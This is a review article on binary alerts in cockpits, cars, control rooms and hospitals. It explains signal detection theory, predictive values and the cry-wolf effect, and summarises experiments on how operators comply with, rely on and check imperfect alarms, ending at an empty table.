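# Binary alerts in aircraft, vehicles, control rooms and medical devices, and how operators come to depend on them

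## What a binary alert is and why rare events make most alerts false

A binary alert is a device or program that classifies a situation as one of two states, usually dangerous or normal, and indicates which by giving an alarm or staying silent. A household smoke detector is a familiar example. Aircraft, cars, industrial control rooms and hospitals contain many others. In these settings, the operator, who receives the alert and decides what to do, often has to act before finding out whether it is true.

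In the first week of March 2025, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots how to avoid an imminent collision, sounded in aircraft near Washington National Airport although no collision was imminent. Two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) wrote in a letter that there had been ten false instructions and three abandoned landings, and blamed the Secret Service's anti-drone equipment. The agency denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. A driver who has glanced at the radio hears a forward collision warning and brakes before looking up. In a process plant, a chime sounds when the water in a tank rises past its upper limit, perhaps only for a few seconds. *ATC Signaling Systems*, a review by Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020) for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a low-blood-pressure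 alarm that goes off in an operating theatre because someone has inflated a cuff on the arm that also holds the pressure sensor.

### From measurement to action

All four alerts work the same way. A sensor takes measurements, and a program turns them into a single number, the score. If the score is above a set value, the threshold, the system gives an alarm. Otherwise it stays silent or shows a green light. Then the operator may or may not act.

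The classifier, which produces the score, can be very simple. For the water tank, the score is the reading itself and the threshold is a fixed limit. A collision alert needs a calculation. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe tested a simulated cockpit display on student pilots. The program predicted how close another aircraft would come and gave an alarm if the distance was under three miles. The classifier may also be a learned model, a program that derives its own scoring rule from past data and may combine many inputs. Banks use such models to flag suspicious transactions, but the models still flag many honest ones, as Douer and Meyer (2023) note in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. Whatever the classifier, the operator receives one of only two messages, so a score just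 above the threshold produces the same alarm as a score far above it.

A binary alert has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the alarm sounds and whether there is danger. An alarm during danger is a hit, and silence during danger is a miss. An alarm without danger is a false alarm, and silence without danger is a correct silence.

It isn't always clear whether an alarm is false. Ruskin and colleagues give the example of a smoke detector set off by burnt toast. The detector has correctly found smoke, but the people in the house count the alarm as false because they wanted to know about fire. An alarm that is technically correct but calls for no action, like this one or the blood-pressure alarm set off by the cuff, is called a nuisance alarm. For collision warnings, Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, separate random false alarms,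 which a driver cannot connect with anything on the road, from unnecessary alarms, where the situation meets the algorithm's criterion for a hazard but not the driver's. An engineer who counts unnecessary alarms as hits will report far better performance than the driver experiences.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Even a well-built device makes errors, and the standard explanation is signal detection theory, a mathematical model of deciding between two possibilities from noisy evidence. Dangerous situations tend to produce higher scores than normal ones, but the ranges overlap because a normal situation sometimes scores high and a dangerous one sometimes scores low. No threshold can therefore separate them completely.

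Two rates describe how the device performs:

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

false alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct silences)

Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the device tells the two kinds of situation apart. It is the distance between the average score in danger and the average score in normal conditions, in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, d′ follows from the two rates, as Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set out:

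d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into its position on the standard normal curve. (In medicine "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate alone, a different quantity.)

Raising d′ requires better sensors or algorithms. Moving the threshold is easy, but it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, an alert with a neutral threshold had a hit rate of 0.78 and a false alarm rate of 0.29, giving a d′ of about 1.3. In their second experiment, they lowered the threshold. The hit rate rose to 0.91 and the false alarm rate to 0.47, while d′ stayed nearly the same.

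For warnings about the future, the threshold also decides how early the alarm comes. Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* explains that an earlier forward collision warning gives the driver more time to avoid the hazard, but that more of these warnings are unnecessary because the sensor erred or the hazard went away by itself.

Where, then, should the threshold lie? Signal detection theory has an answer in terms of β, the ratio that states how much more likely the score at the threshold is in danger than in normal conditions. A high β means a strict threshold. The best setting is

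β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

where p is the base rate, the frequency of the dangerous state before any alert is considered, and each cost is the loss compared with the correct message. Rare dangers push the threshold up and costly misses push it down. In safety work the second term usually weighs heavily. A missed collision kills people, whereas a false alarm seems to cost a moment's attention, so designers choose low thresholds. Ruskin and colleagues report that makers of medical equipment deliberately choose default settings that catch as many true events as possible, and that designers of air traffic control equipment do the same. Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025), in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, find this preference for excess alarms across domains.

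This reasoning is sound only if a false alarm does little harm. It leaves out the cry-wolf effect, in which operators respond to alarms more slowly or less often after many false ones, so each false alarm slightly weakens the response to the next true one.

### What the base rate does to an alarm

Hit rate and false alarm rate answer a tester's question: given danger, or given none, how often does the device respond correctly? An operator in front of an alarm needs the reverse. Given this alarm, how likely is danger? The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences during which all really is well:

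PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms)

NPV = correct silences / (correct silences + misses)

Writing h for the hit rate and f for the false alarm rate, Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same quantities from the properties of the device and the base rate p:

PPV = hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

NPV = (1 − f)(1 − p) / [(1 − f)(1 − p) + (1 − h)p]

A device with a hit rate of 0.99 and a false alarm rate of 0.01 is very good. Its d′ is about 4.7, more than three times that of the alert in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments. Suppose it examines a million cases, of which one in 10,000 is dangerous.

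| | Dangerous (100 cases) | Normal (999,900 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 hits | 9,999 false alarms | 10,098 |
| Silence | 1 miss | 989,901 correct silences | 989,902 |

The PPV is 99 / 10,098, or about 1%, so the operator gets 101 false alarms for every true one. The false alarm rate of 1% is the share of normal cases that trigger an alarm. About 99% of alarms are still false, because there are 9,999 normal cases for each dangerous one. The NPV is 99.9999%, with one miss in almost a million cases where the device stays silent.

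Such an alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance of danger nearly a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The chance remains small because it was so low to begin with.

Now let the same device work in places where danger is more or less common.

| Base rate of danger | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99.99% |
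| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 99.999% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 99.9999% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 99.99999% |

The device is the same in every row. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues explain in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* that the hit and false alarm rates are stable as long as the detector and the two kinds of situation stay the same, while the predictive values shift with the frequency of danger. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) used this effect to produce alarms with PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9, varying only how often faults occurred in a simulated quality-control task.

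The middle of the table also illustrates a rule of thumb that Matthews (2025) recommends for medical screening tests. If a test's error rates are higher than the base rate of the condition, a positive result is probably wrong. With error rates of 1%, an alarm is equally likely to be true or false at a base rate of 1 in 100, and most alarms are false at lower base rates.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that the PPV of automatic warnings is often low, even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds, because the dangers they are designed to detect are so rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this argument to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, at a time when cheap radar and accurate algorithms for particular types of crash were becoming available. They showed analytically that these advances might not produce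 warnings that drivers could believe. Collisions are so infrequent that even a system with a high hit rate and a low false alarm rate would give most of its alarms when no collision was about to happen.

A stricter threshold would make a larger share of alarms true, but the device would miss more dangerous events. For the device in the example, under the same normal-curve assumptions, half of the alarms are true once the false alarm rate falls to about 0.00008. The hit rate is then only about 0.81, so the device misses 19 dangerous events in every 100 instead of one. The original threshold can be a careful design choice even though its PPV is 1%. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula for β* makes it the best setting if a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, which is a plausible ratio when a miss could mean an air collision.

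This helps explain why the people who build alerts and the people who use them disagree about how good they are. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) describes an imaginary scanner for air cargo. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain a threat. The scanner finds 90 of these and gives 500 false alarms on the other 10,000 items, so the developer sees a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The staff who open the flagged items find a threat in 15% of them. Both sets of figures are correct. Manzey and colleagues note that operators can form a rough idea of the PPV and NPV from experience, but not of the hit rate and false alarm rate.

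Laboratory tests can mislead because they need frequent events to collect enough data in a few hours. Participants therefore often work with alarms that are true much more often than those in service. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, 46 of every 80 approaching aircraft were on a conflicting course, and 78% of the alarms were true. If only one aircraft in 100 were on a conflicting course, fewer than 3% of the same system's alarms would be true. Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that in some air traffic control systems well over half of the conflict alarms may be false.

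All these figures depend on counting cases. A scanner examines items one by one, but a heart monitor or a gas detector runs continuously, so the separate occasions for a false alarm cannot be counted. Cazares notes that evaluators of such systems often report false alarms per hour, or per unit of distance or area, instead. PPV can still be calculated for these systems, unlike NPV, because it needs only a count of alarms.

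### Compliance, reliance and trust

An operator can depend on an alert through compliance, which means taking the action an alarm calls for when it sounds, or through reliance, which means taking no precaution as long as no alarm sounds. In Ruskin and colleagues' illustration, people who comply with a fire alarm leave the building at once, and people who rely on it take its silence to mean that there is no fire. PPV is the relevant figure for compliance, and NPV for reliance. In the worked example, a rational operator would have good reason to rely on the silence and to doubt each alarm.

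Doubting an alarm and ignoring it are different things, however. Botzer and colleagues set out the rule for an operator who wants the best average outcome and has no other evidence. It comes to acting on the alarm whenever

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (1 − PPV) / PPV

With the example's PPV, the right-hand side is 101. If failing to respond to a real danger does more than 101 times as much harm as responding to a false alarm, the operator should act on every alarm, even though almost all of them are false. This is plausibly true for a pilot with a collision alarm, but it may not be for a nurse who must leave one patient to attend to another's alarm, since each needless response takes care away from the first patient.

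Trust is the operator's attitude towards the system and is distinct from either behaviour. The three often occur together, but not always. A pilot may distrust a collision alarm and still follow it because procedure requires it, and a controller with great confidence in a system may respond late because of other work. Obeying an alarm is therefore not enough to show that the operator believed it.

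### When an operator cannot check an alert

The staff in Cazares's cargo example open every flagged item, so a false alarm only gives them some extra work. Opening the item is a cross-check, which means looking at other data to find out whether an alert is true before acting on it. An operator who can cross-check can comply with the alert, ignore it or investigate, but one who can't has only the PPV and the stakes to go on. Operators may be unable to evaluate an alert for four reasons, which recur in every setting from cockpit to hospital ward.

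An operator may have no data other than the alert. Manzey and colleagues give the remote smoke detector and the in-flight icing alert as examples. Someone in a distant control room cannot smell the smoke, and a crew may have no separate indication of ice. Douer and Meyer describe a modern form of the problem, in which a person gets all information about an event through a system that collects it from more sensors than anyone could monitor unaided. Even an operator with several screens may then have no independent evidence.

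Operators may not have time to check an alert. Checking delays the response and takes attention from their other tasks. Ruskin and colleagues observe that even a valid medical alarm may leave very little time before a patient comes to harm. An earlier alarm would give operators more time to check, but, as with Jones's collision warnings, it would be less accurate and so need more checking. Wickens and Colcombe make the same point about aircraft, where predictions of two flight paths become less certain the further ahead they extend.

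An operator who can see the data behind an alert may lack the skill to interpret it. For example, electrical interference from a surgical cautery tool can set off a heart monitor's alarm for a fatal rhythm. The monitor displays its trace to anyone at the bedside, and a clinician trained to read it may recognise the interference, but a visitor sees only a jagged line. Signal detection theory treats the person as a second detector with their own d′, a measure of how well they can tell a real event from noise. If that d′ is close to zero, looking at the data adds almost nothing.

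Finally, the operator may not know how the classifier works. An operator who knows what a device measures and where its threshold lies can tell which false alarms to expect. For example, someone who knows that a smoke detector responds to smoke, and that there is bread in the toaster, can probably guess what set off the alarm. With learned models, operators often lack this knowledge. Douer and Meyer describe systems so opaque that people can no longer supervise them, and bank employees who must make the final decision about flagged transactions without being able to oversee the model that flagged them. An employee can still check a transaction by telephoning the customer, but can't judge the alert by how the model produced it.

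These obstacles depend on the person and the moment as much as on the device. An anaesthetist can check an alarm that a patient's relative cannot, but may be unable to do so with both hands occupied. Several obstacles can also occur together. A driver who hears a collision warning has perhaps a second or two to react, no training in the system and no idea how it estimates risk. Another five seconds would give the driver time to look at the road, but no more knowledge of why the warning sounded.

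## How people respond to alerts they cannot check

An operator who cannot check an alarm must decide whether to act on it from the PPV and the stakes alone. These determine what a perfectly consistent operator would do. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have compared that standard with how real people behave, most of them students working on simulated tasks.

### The respond-or-ignore rule

The rule from Botzer and colleagues for acting on an alarm follows from comparing the average costs of the two choices. Let F be the cost of a false response, which means acting when there is no danger, and M the cost of a miss, which here includes ignoring a true alarm, both relative to the correct response. Acting is a mistake if the alarm is false, and ignoring it is a mistake if the alarm is true, so

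cost of acting = (1 − PPV) × F

cost of ignoring = PPV × M

Acting is better when it costs less on average, which is the case when

PPV > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is a threshold for the PPV. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, so the operator should act when most alarms are true. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false response, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

The table applies the rule to 100 alarms with a PPV of 0.3, where a false response costs 1.

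| Policy | True alarms ignored | False responses | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to all | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Respond to none | 30 | 0 | 30 | 1,500 |
| Respond to 30%, chosen at random | 21 | 21 | 42 | 1,071 |

Suppose 70% of alarms are false and the operator cannot tell which. Ignoring every alarm is best if missing a true alarm is only as bad as responding to a false one, and responding to every alarm is best if a miss is much worse. Responding to only some of them is never the best policy. If an operator responds to 30 alarms in 100, on average 21 of those 30 will be false.

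The same threshold applies when no alarm sounds. The chance of danger is then 1 − NPV, and the operator should still act if that chance exceeds F / (F + M). For someone with no other evidence, an alarm is therefore useful only if the threshold lies between 1 − NPV and the PPV. Otherwise the best action is the same whether or not the alarm sounds.

The rule assumes that the consequences of a wrong decision are the same for every alarm, which is often untrue in real work. Responding to a false alarm is more disruptive when the operator is busy. An operator who answers alarms in quiet moments and ignores them in busy ones may be following the rule exactly, although an observer would see only a mixture of responses.

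### Probability matching and slow responses

Many people answer some alarms and ignore others. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding mental and motor task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all the alarms or none.

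Students who match their response rate to the PPV, the share of alarms that are true, make more wrong choices than necessary. If 75% of alarms are true and a student answers a random 75% of them, the student makes the right choice for 62.5% of alarms (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Answering every alarm would be right 75% of the time. When only 25% are true, matching is again right 62.5% of the time, while ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time.

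Differences in the stakes might explain some of this mixing. The alarms had three levels of urgency, shown by green, yellow or red lights and matching sounds from civilian cockpits. A student who answered only the red ones could have been applying the rule with a higher M for those. However, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation behind the article, found that urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an ongoing debate about whether matching is a sophisticated way of coping with uncertainty or a limit of human reasoning. Matching would make sense if true alarms came in a pattern that people could learn, but in most laboratory tasks they come at random.

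Matching produces a cry-wolf effect, because people answer fewer alarms as the PPV falls. They may also answer more slowly. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured this delay while participants worked on a tracking task, with bonuses and penalties based on both tracking accuracy and speed of response to warnings. Participants responded quickly at high PPVs and mostly slowly at low ones. At intermediate PPVs, response times fell into two clusters, one short and one long. Manzey and colleagues report that most responses were quick at PPVs of 0.39 and above, and that the clear shift to slow responses came at 0.25, the lowest PPV tested.

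People still responded at once when about 60% of warnings were false. Getty and colleagues judged the participants' strategies to be essentially optimal for the payoffs. A quick response could disturb the tracking task, so it was worthwhile only if the warning was likely enough to be true. A slow response to an alarm is therefore not always due to inattention.

### Four experiments in a simulated chemical plant

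The most detailed evidence comes from Manzey and colleagues, who ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated control room. Participants ordered chemicals by subtracting one number from another and typing in the result. Meanwhile, containers of the finished product passed a control station, about six a minute. An alert showed a green light if the product seemed sound and a red light if it seemed faulty. The participant had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. A correct decision earned two points, while passing a faulty product or sending a sound one for rework lost two. Each correct chemical order earned 1.5 points, and participants received a cash bonus for their points.

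The alert always had a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.4. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers from 5% to 81% to produce PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each participant worked with only one PPV. Before the experiment, participants practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each mistake, and then saw a table of how many true and false alarms to expect.

In experiment 1, 56 students could not check the lights. By the second block of 100 containers, they were responding to an average of about 16% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1, and to almost all of them at 0.7 and 0.9. At PPVs up to 0.5, the averages looked like almost perfect probability matching, but individual participants behaved quite differently.

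| PPV | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Mixed their responses | Obeyed at least 90% of alarms | Average response rate of those who mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 10 | – |

Of the 35 participants with PPVs of 0.5 or below, 16 ignored nearly all alarms, 16 mixed their responses and 3 obeyed nearly all. The averages combined people who had nearly stopped responding with people who still responded fairly often. Even those who mixed their responses did not match the PPV closely, and tended to answer a larger share of alarms than were true. The difference was statistically significant at every PPV except 0.3, where the group had only five people.

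Because both mistakes carried the same penalty, the threshold in this experiment was 0.5. The best policy was to ignore every alarm at PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3 and to obey every alarm at 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.5, the two policies earned the same from the alarm task. Ignoring alarms also left more time for ordering, and participants with PPVs up to 0.5 sent more orders than the rest. By the experiment's scoring, the people with the strongest cry-wolf effect at 0.1 and 0.3 had found the best policy, and those who kept answering some alarms lost points. Manzey and colleagues suspect that the people who kept answering were reluctant to stay passive during an alarm and hoped to catch some real faults by chance.

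Participants were less ready to override a green light. At the highest base rate, the negative predictive value (NPV) was only 0.41, so most containers with a green light were faulty. Under the rule, participants should have reworked every container with a green light, but only two of the ten in that group came close to doing so.

Altogether, 21 of the 56 participants mixed their responses, a much smaller share than in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues. The practice, exact figures and cash bonus may partly explain the difference, since all three help people find the best policy, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

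### What changes when people can check

A cross-check adds a third choice. Suppose that a check always reveals the truth and costs K in time or lost work, whatever it reveals. It is the best choice when K is lower than both the average cost of acting and the average cost of ignoring, which is the case when

K / M < PPV < 1 − K / F

Jessie Yang proposed this rule, and Schuler, whom Yang supervised, sets it out. If the loss from a check is a quarter of the loss from either a miss or a false response, checking is worthwhile at PPVs between 0.25 and 0.75. If the loss from a miss rises to 50 times that from a false response, and nothing else changes, the lower limit drops to 0.005 while the upper limit stays at 0.75. More serious misses are thus a reason to check very doubtful alarms, but not alarms that are probably true. If the loss from checking is large enough, the lower limit exceeds the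 upper one and checking is never worthwhile.

In experiment 2, Manzey and colleagues gave 80 new participants a way to check the alerts. Participants could open an image of the heat distribution in a container, and this image always showed correctly whether the product was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. The researchers expected people to check most at a PPV of 0.5 and to stop checking near the extremes.

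Checking was the most common response at every positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alarms that are correct) from 0.1 to 0.7. The cry-wolf effect had almost disappeared, with only two of the 32 participants at 0.1 and 0.3 ignoring more than half of their alarms and none ignoring over 90%. At 0.9, participants mostly obeyed without checking, although most of them still checked a good part of the alarms. Participants made the right decision for 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 but for only 82% at 0.7, because those with the least believable alarms relied most on the images.

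Checking alarms reduced participants' work on the other task. At PPVs up to 0.5, they sent about 61 orders per block, compared with about 75 in experiment 1. Most of this checking seems to have been worthwhile, judging by the figures from Manzey and colleagues, although they call it over-checking. The 14 lost orders were worth 21 points. There were roughly 40 to 50 alarms per block, and people checked most of them, so each check lost them about half a point. A wrong decision instead of a right one lost them four. On these figures, checking was worthwhile at PPVs between about 0.13 and 0.87. This estimate is rough because it compares different groups of students, but it implies that they were right to check at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They checked too much mainly at 0.1, where they still lost few points by doing so.

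The rule does not explain the difference between the two extremes. At a PPV of 0.9, many participants accepted a one-in-ten risk of reworking a sound container, but at 0.1 they refused a one-in-ten risk of passing a faulty one, although the penalty was the same. Perhaps the story about a chemical plant made faulty products seem worse than needless rework. Manzey and colleagues also consider a more general bias, in which people find it easier to accept a mistake made by following an alarm than one made by ignoring it. Their experiments cannot separate these explanations.

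In experiment 3, with 60 participants, the researchers lengthened the check to about 14 seconds by requiring people to look at pressure as well as temperature. People checked somewhat less often, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three ignored more than 80% of alarms. Experiment 4, also with 60 participants, went back to the shorter check and added a third task, exchanging coolant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. The third task had a larger effect. At a PPV of 0.1, participants ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At 0.7, they obeyed most alarms without checking. They still checked more than half the time only at 0.3 and 0.5.

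The cry-wolf effect returned in experiment 4, as the rule predicts, because checking an alarm now took time from two other tasks. This raised K, which narrows the range of PPVs at which checking is worthwhile. By the same reasoning, the 14-second check should have led people to ignore more alarms, but it hardly did. Competing work seems to matter more than the length of the check, at least for delays of this size.

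Earlier experiments found a similar pattern. Manzey and colleagues cite Bliss's 2003 review of his own studies, in which the alarms had positive predictive values (PPVs) between 0.5 and 0.75. When participants could check the alarms, between 0 and 12% of them responded to every alarm or to none, compared with up to 52% when they could not check.

People also check when there is no alert. When the NPV in experiment 2 fell from 0.98 to 0.93, participants went from almost never checking green lights to checking about 40% of them. With the extra task in experiment 4, participants checked only about 9% at the lower NPV. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, studied an easier kind of check, a glance at gauges that were always in view. They tracked the eyes of 65 students in a simulated flight task, some of whom had alarms that detected between 69%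 and 94% of faults. All groups with an alarm monitored better than the group without one, but the students with the least reliable alarm had to give more attention to the gauges and did worse on another task.

### Learning whether checking is worthwhile

Participants in the chemical plant study knew the PPV before they started, whereas Schuler's participants had to learn it during the task. In a simulated drone mission, 125 students used a joystick to steer a drifting target while an alert indicated whether four camera images contained a threat. They could view either the tracking display or the images, so they lost sight of the target when they checked an alert. Five groups each completed 100 trials with a different PPV (0.18, 0.33, 0.46, 0.57 or 0.67). They were not told the PPV but got feedback after every trial.

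A correct decision about a threat earned up to five points. Participants scored an average of 3.97 fewer tracking points in trials where they checked than in trials where they did not. If checking lost them that many points, then under the rule it was not worthwhile at any PPV, and the best policy was to ignore every alarm in the three groups with a PPV below 0.5 and obey every alarm in the two above. The estimate of the points lost by checking is uncertain, because participants chose when to check, and those who checked most may simply have been worse at tracking.

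In the first 25 trials, the groups checked between 63% and 85% of alarms on average. In the last 25, they checked between 40% and 65%. The PPV affected what participants did instead of checking. At a PPV of 0.18, the share of alarms they ignored without checking rose from 8% to 36%, and at 0.67 the share they obeyed without checking rose from 34% to 54%. The group at 0.46 was the exception. It checked more alarms than any other group, and as its checking declined over the trials, it began to obey more alarms, although ignoring them would have earned slightly more.

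Most people were moving slowly towards the best policy. In the last quarter, 45 of the 125 participants were still checking over 90% of their alarms, down from 59 in the first. A cry-wolf effect developed even though participants could check the alarms. Manzey and colleagues had seen this only under high workload, but the two results are compatible because checking was so burdensome in this task.

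Schuler also combined results from 22 studies in which people used an imperfect alert while doing another task. For each percentage-point increase in PPV, the share of alarms that participants obeyed without checking rose by about 0.74 percentage points. Checks became less frequent as the PPV rose, and the two trends crossed at a PPV of about 0.7, but the trend for checks comes from only three publications. The individual results from the chemical plant are a reason not to interpret the smooth rise in obedience as probability matching, although it looks similar. A group average of 50% can come from people who each obey half of the alarms, or from a group in which half obey all and half obey none.

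### Distrust or a reasonable policy

An operator who ignores alarms may distrust them, or may have decided that responding isn't worth the effort. If distrust were the cause, people who thought that few alarms were correct (a low positive predictive value, or PPV) should trust the alarm less, and this lower trust should lead them to respond less.

In *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey tested this with what appear to be the same 56 participants as in experiment 1. After the practice block, participants estimated how often the alarm was right (its PPV) and marked their trust in it on a 20-centimetre line. Their estimates were fairly accurate, though too high at a PPV of 0.1 and too low at 0.7 and 0.9. Estimated PPV predicted how often people responded (r = 0.65) much better than trust (r = 0.30), and trust did not explain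 the link between estimated PPV and behaviour.

Trust was lower when half of the alarms were correct (a PPV of 0.5) than at any other level, including a PPV of 0.1. Participants apparently placed some trust in an alarm that was predictably wrong. This makes sense if they understood trust as knowing what to expect, but it also shows that a single trust rating can leave out a lot. Wiczorek and Manzey acknowledge that limit and note that other researchers have found a close link between trust and responses. They add that people who can never compare an alarm with the underlying data have little chance to develop trust based on understanding how the system works.

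The contrast between experiments 1 and 2 is stronger evidence that participants were following a reasonable policy. The alarms and their PPVs were the same in both experiments, but almost nobody ignored most of their alarms once they could check them. If participants in experiment 1 had stopped paying attention to an alarm they disliked, an eight-second check should not have made such a difference. However, such a policy does not explain why 16 people at low PPVs answered some alarms and ignored others.

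The costs determine whether the policy is reasonable outside the laboratory. In experiment 1, a missed fault cost the same as needless rework. If it had cost 50 times as much, the threshold would have been about 2%, and ignoring alarms would have been the wrong policy at all five PPVs. At a PPV of 0.1, ignoring 100 alarms would then have cost as much as 500 needless reworks, compared with 90 for answering all of them. In four of the five groups, the chance of a fault behind a green light was also above 2%, so the best policy there would have been to rework every container regardless of the light.

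These experiments do not show whether people would adjust their behaviour that far. In experiment 2, people were reluctant to ignore doubtful alarms, which suggests that they would adjust in the right direction. But operators feel the burden of each needless response at once and may never experience the disaster that the alarm is for. They can therefore judge the consequences differently from their employer or a passenger. Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond every time to alarms that concern severe dangers and that nobody can check.

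The participants were also students who worked with one alert for less than an hour, not trained operators with years of experience and a duty to follow procedures. Responding took a click or two, whereas stopping a process or evacuating a building takes far more effort, so the experiments probably overstate how readily people obey alarms with high PPVs. The checks in the chemical plant always gave the right answer, but an instrument reading or a camera image may be wrong. Alarms were also frequent enough that participants could learn within minutes how often they were correct. Even at a PPV of 0.1, the lowest in any of these experiments, one sounded about every 19 seconds. An operator might need years to gather the same experience with a rare alarm.

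## What false alarms and misses each do to trust

Most experiments on alerts that people cannot check are about how people respond to an alarm. But operators spend far more time with the alert silent, and must also decide how much to depend on that silence. Since the early 2000s, researchers have disagreed about whether false alarms weaken only compliance (acting on alarms) and misses weaken only reliance (depending on silence), or whether one kind of error can weaken both.

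### Meyer's proposal

The distinction between compliance and reliance comes from Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) uses the example of a cockpit alert for carburettor ice, which can stop the engine. Under the respond-or-ignore rule, only the PPV matters to the pilot when the alert sounds, and only the NPV when it is silent, so compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV.

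Researchers often restate this as a claim that false alarms affect compliance and misses affect reliance, which is only roughly the same. Suppose that 50 of 100 cases are dangerous, and that an alert has 45 hits, 5 misses, 5 false alarms and 45 correct silences. Its PPV and NPV are both 0.9. If the false alarms increase to 15 and the misses stay the same, the PPV falls to 0.75, but the NPV also falls slightly, to 0.875, because there are fewer correct silences. An operator would have a small reason to rely less on the silence. This effect is negligible when danger is rare, but danger is usually common in laboratory tasks. A fair test of Meyer's proposal has to change one predictive value and hold the other constant.

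### Measuring compliance and reliance

The simplest measures are the share of alarms that people act on and the share of silences in which they do nothing. But people might have done the same without an alert. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), therefore compare each person's decisions with and without the alert, using the person's own threshold:

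c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The two rates here describe the person's answers. A lower c means that the person needs less evidence to report danger. The two behaviours are then shifts in c:

compliance = c without an alert − c after an alarm

reliance = c after an all-clear − c without an alert

For example, someone who inspects images without an alert might find 69% of the targets and wrongly report a target in 31% of the other images, which makes c zero. If these figures rise to 93% and 69% after an alarm, c falls to about −1, so compliance is about 1. The person now needs much less evidence to report a target, but is no better at telling the images apart. A compliance of zero means that the alert has not shifted the person's threshold.

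Other researchers measure how quickly people respond, where they look, or how well they do a second task while the alert is silent. These measures do not always agree.

### Warnings that carry no information

*Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (Meyer, 2001) reports the first experiment to suggest the distinction. Students made visual judgements in a simulated production task with help from a binary warning. The warnings varied in validity, with some having none, and in how close they were to the thing being judged.

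A warning carries no information if it is equally likely to sound in danger and in normal conditions. The hit rate then equals the false alarm rate and, by the formulas for PPV and NPV, the chance of danger is the same after an alarm as after silence. If a fifth of products are faulty, for instance, a fifth of those with a warning are faulty, and so are a fifth of those without one. The best policy is to ignore the warning when judging each product.

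The students only partly adjusted their responses to match the warning's validity. They improved with practice but kept responding to the worthless warnings throughout the experiment. They found these especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with continuous information. They did not make the best use of the valid warnings either.

Compliance therefore follows the PPV less closely than the theory requires. This is compatible with the chemical plant experiments because the tasks differed. Many participants in those experiments ignored nearly all alarms at a PPV of 0.1, even though an alarm meant that a fault was twice as likely, but they had no other evidence and could settle on one policy for every alarm. Meyer's students had to make an uncertain judgement each time, and a warning could influence that judgement even if they knew the warning was worthless.

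### Do false alarms also weaken reliance?

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, the technical report behind a 2007 journal article, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether the two behaviours are independent. They asked 32 undergraduates to track a moving target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and to press a key when the gauge left its permitted range. Each student completed 80 scored 30-second trials, half of which contained a failure. One group worked without an alert, and the other three had a spoken alert whose errors differed by group.

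| Alert | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
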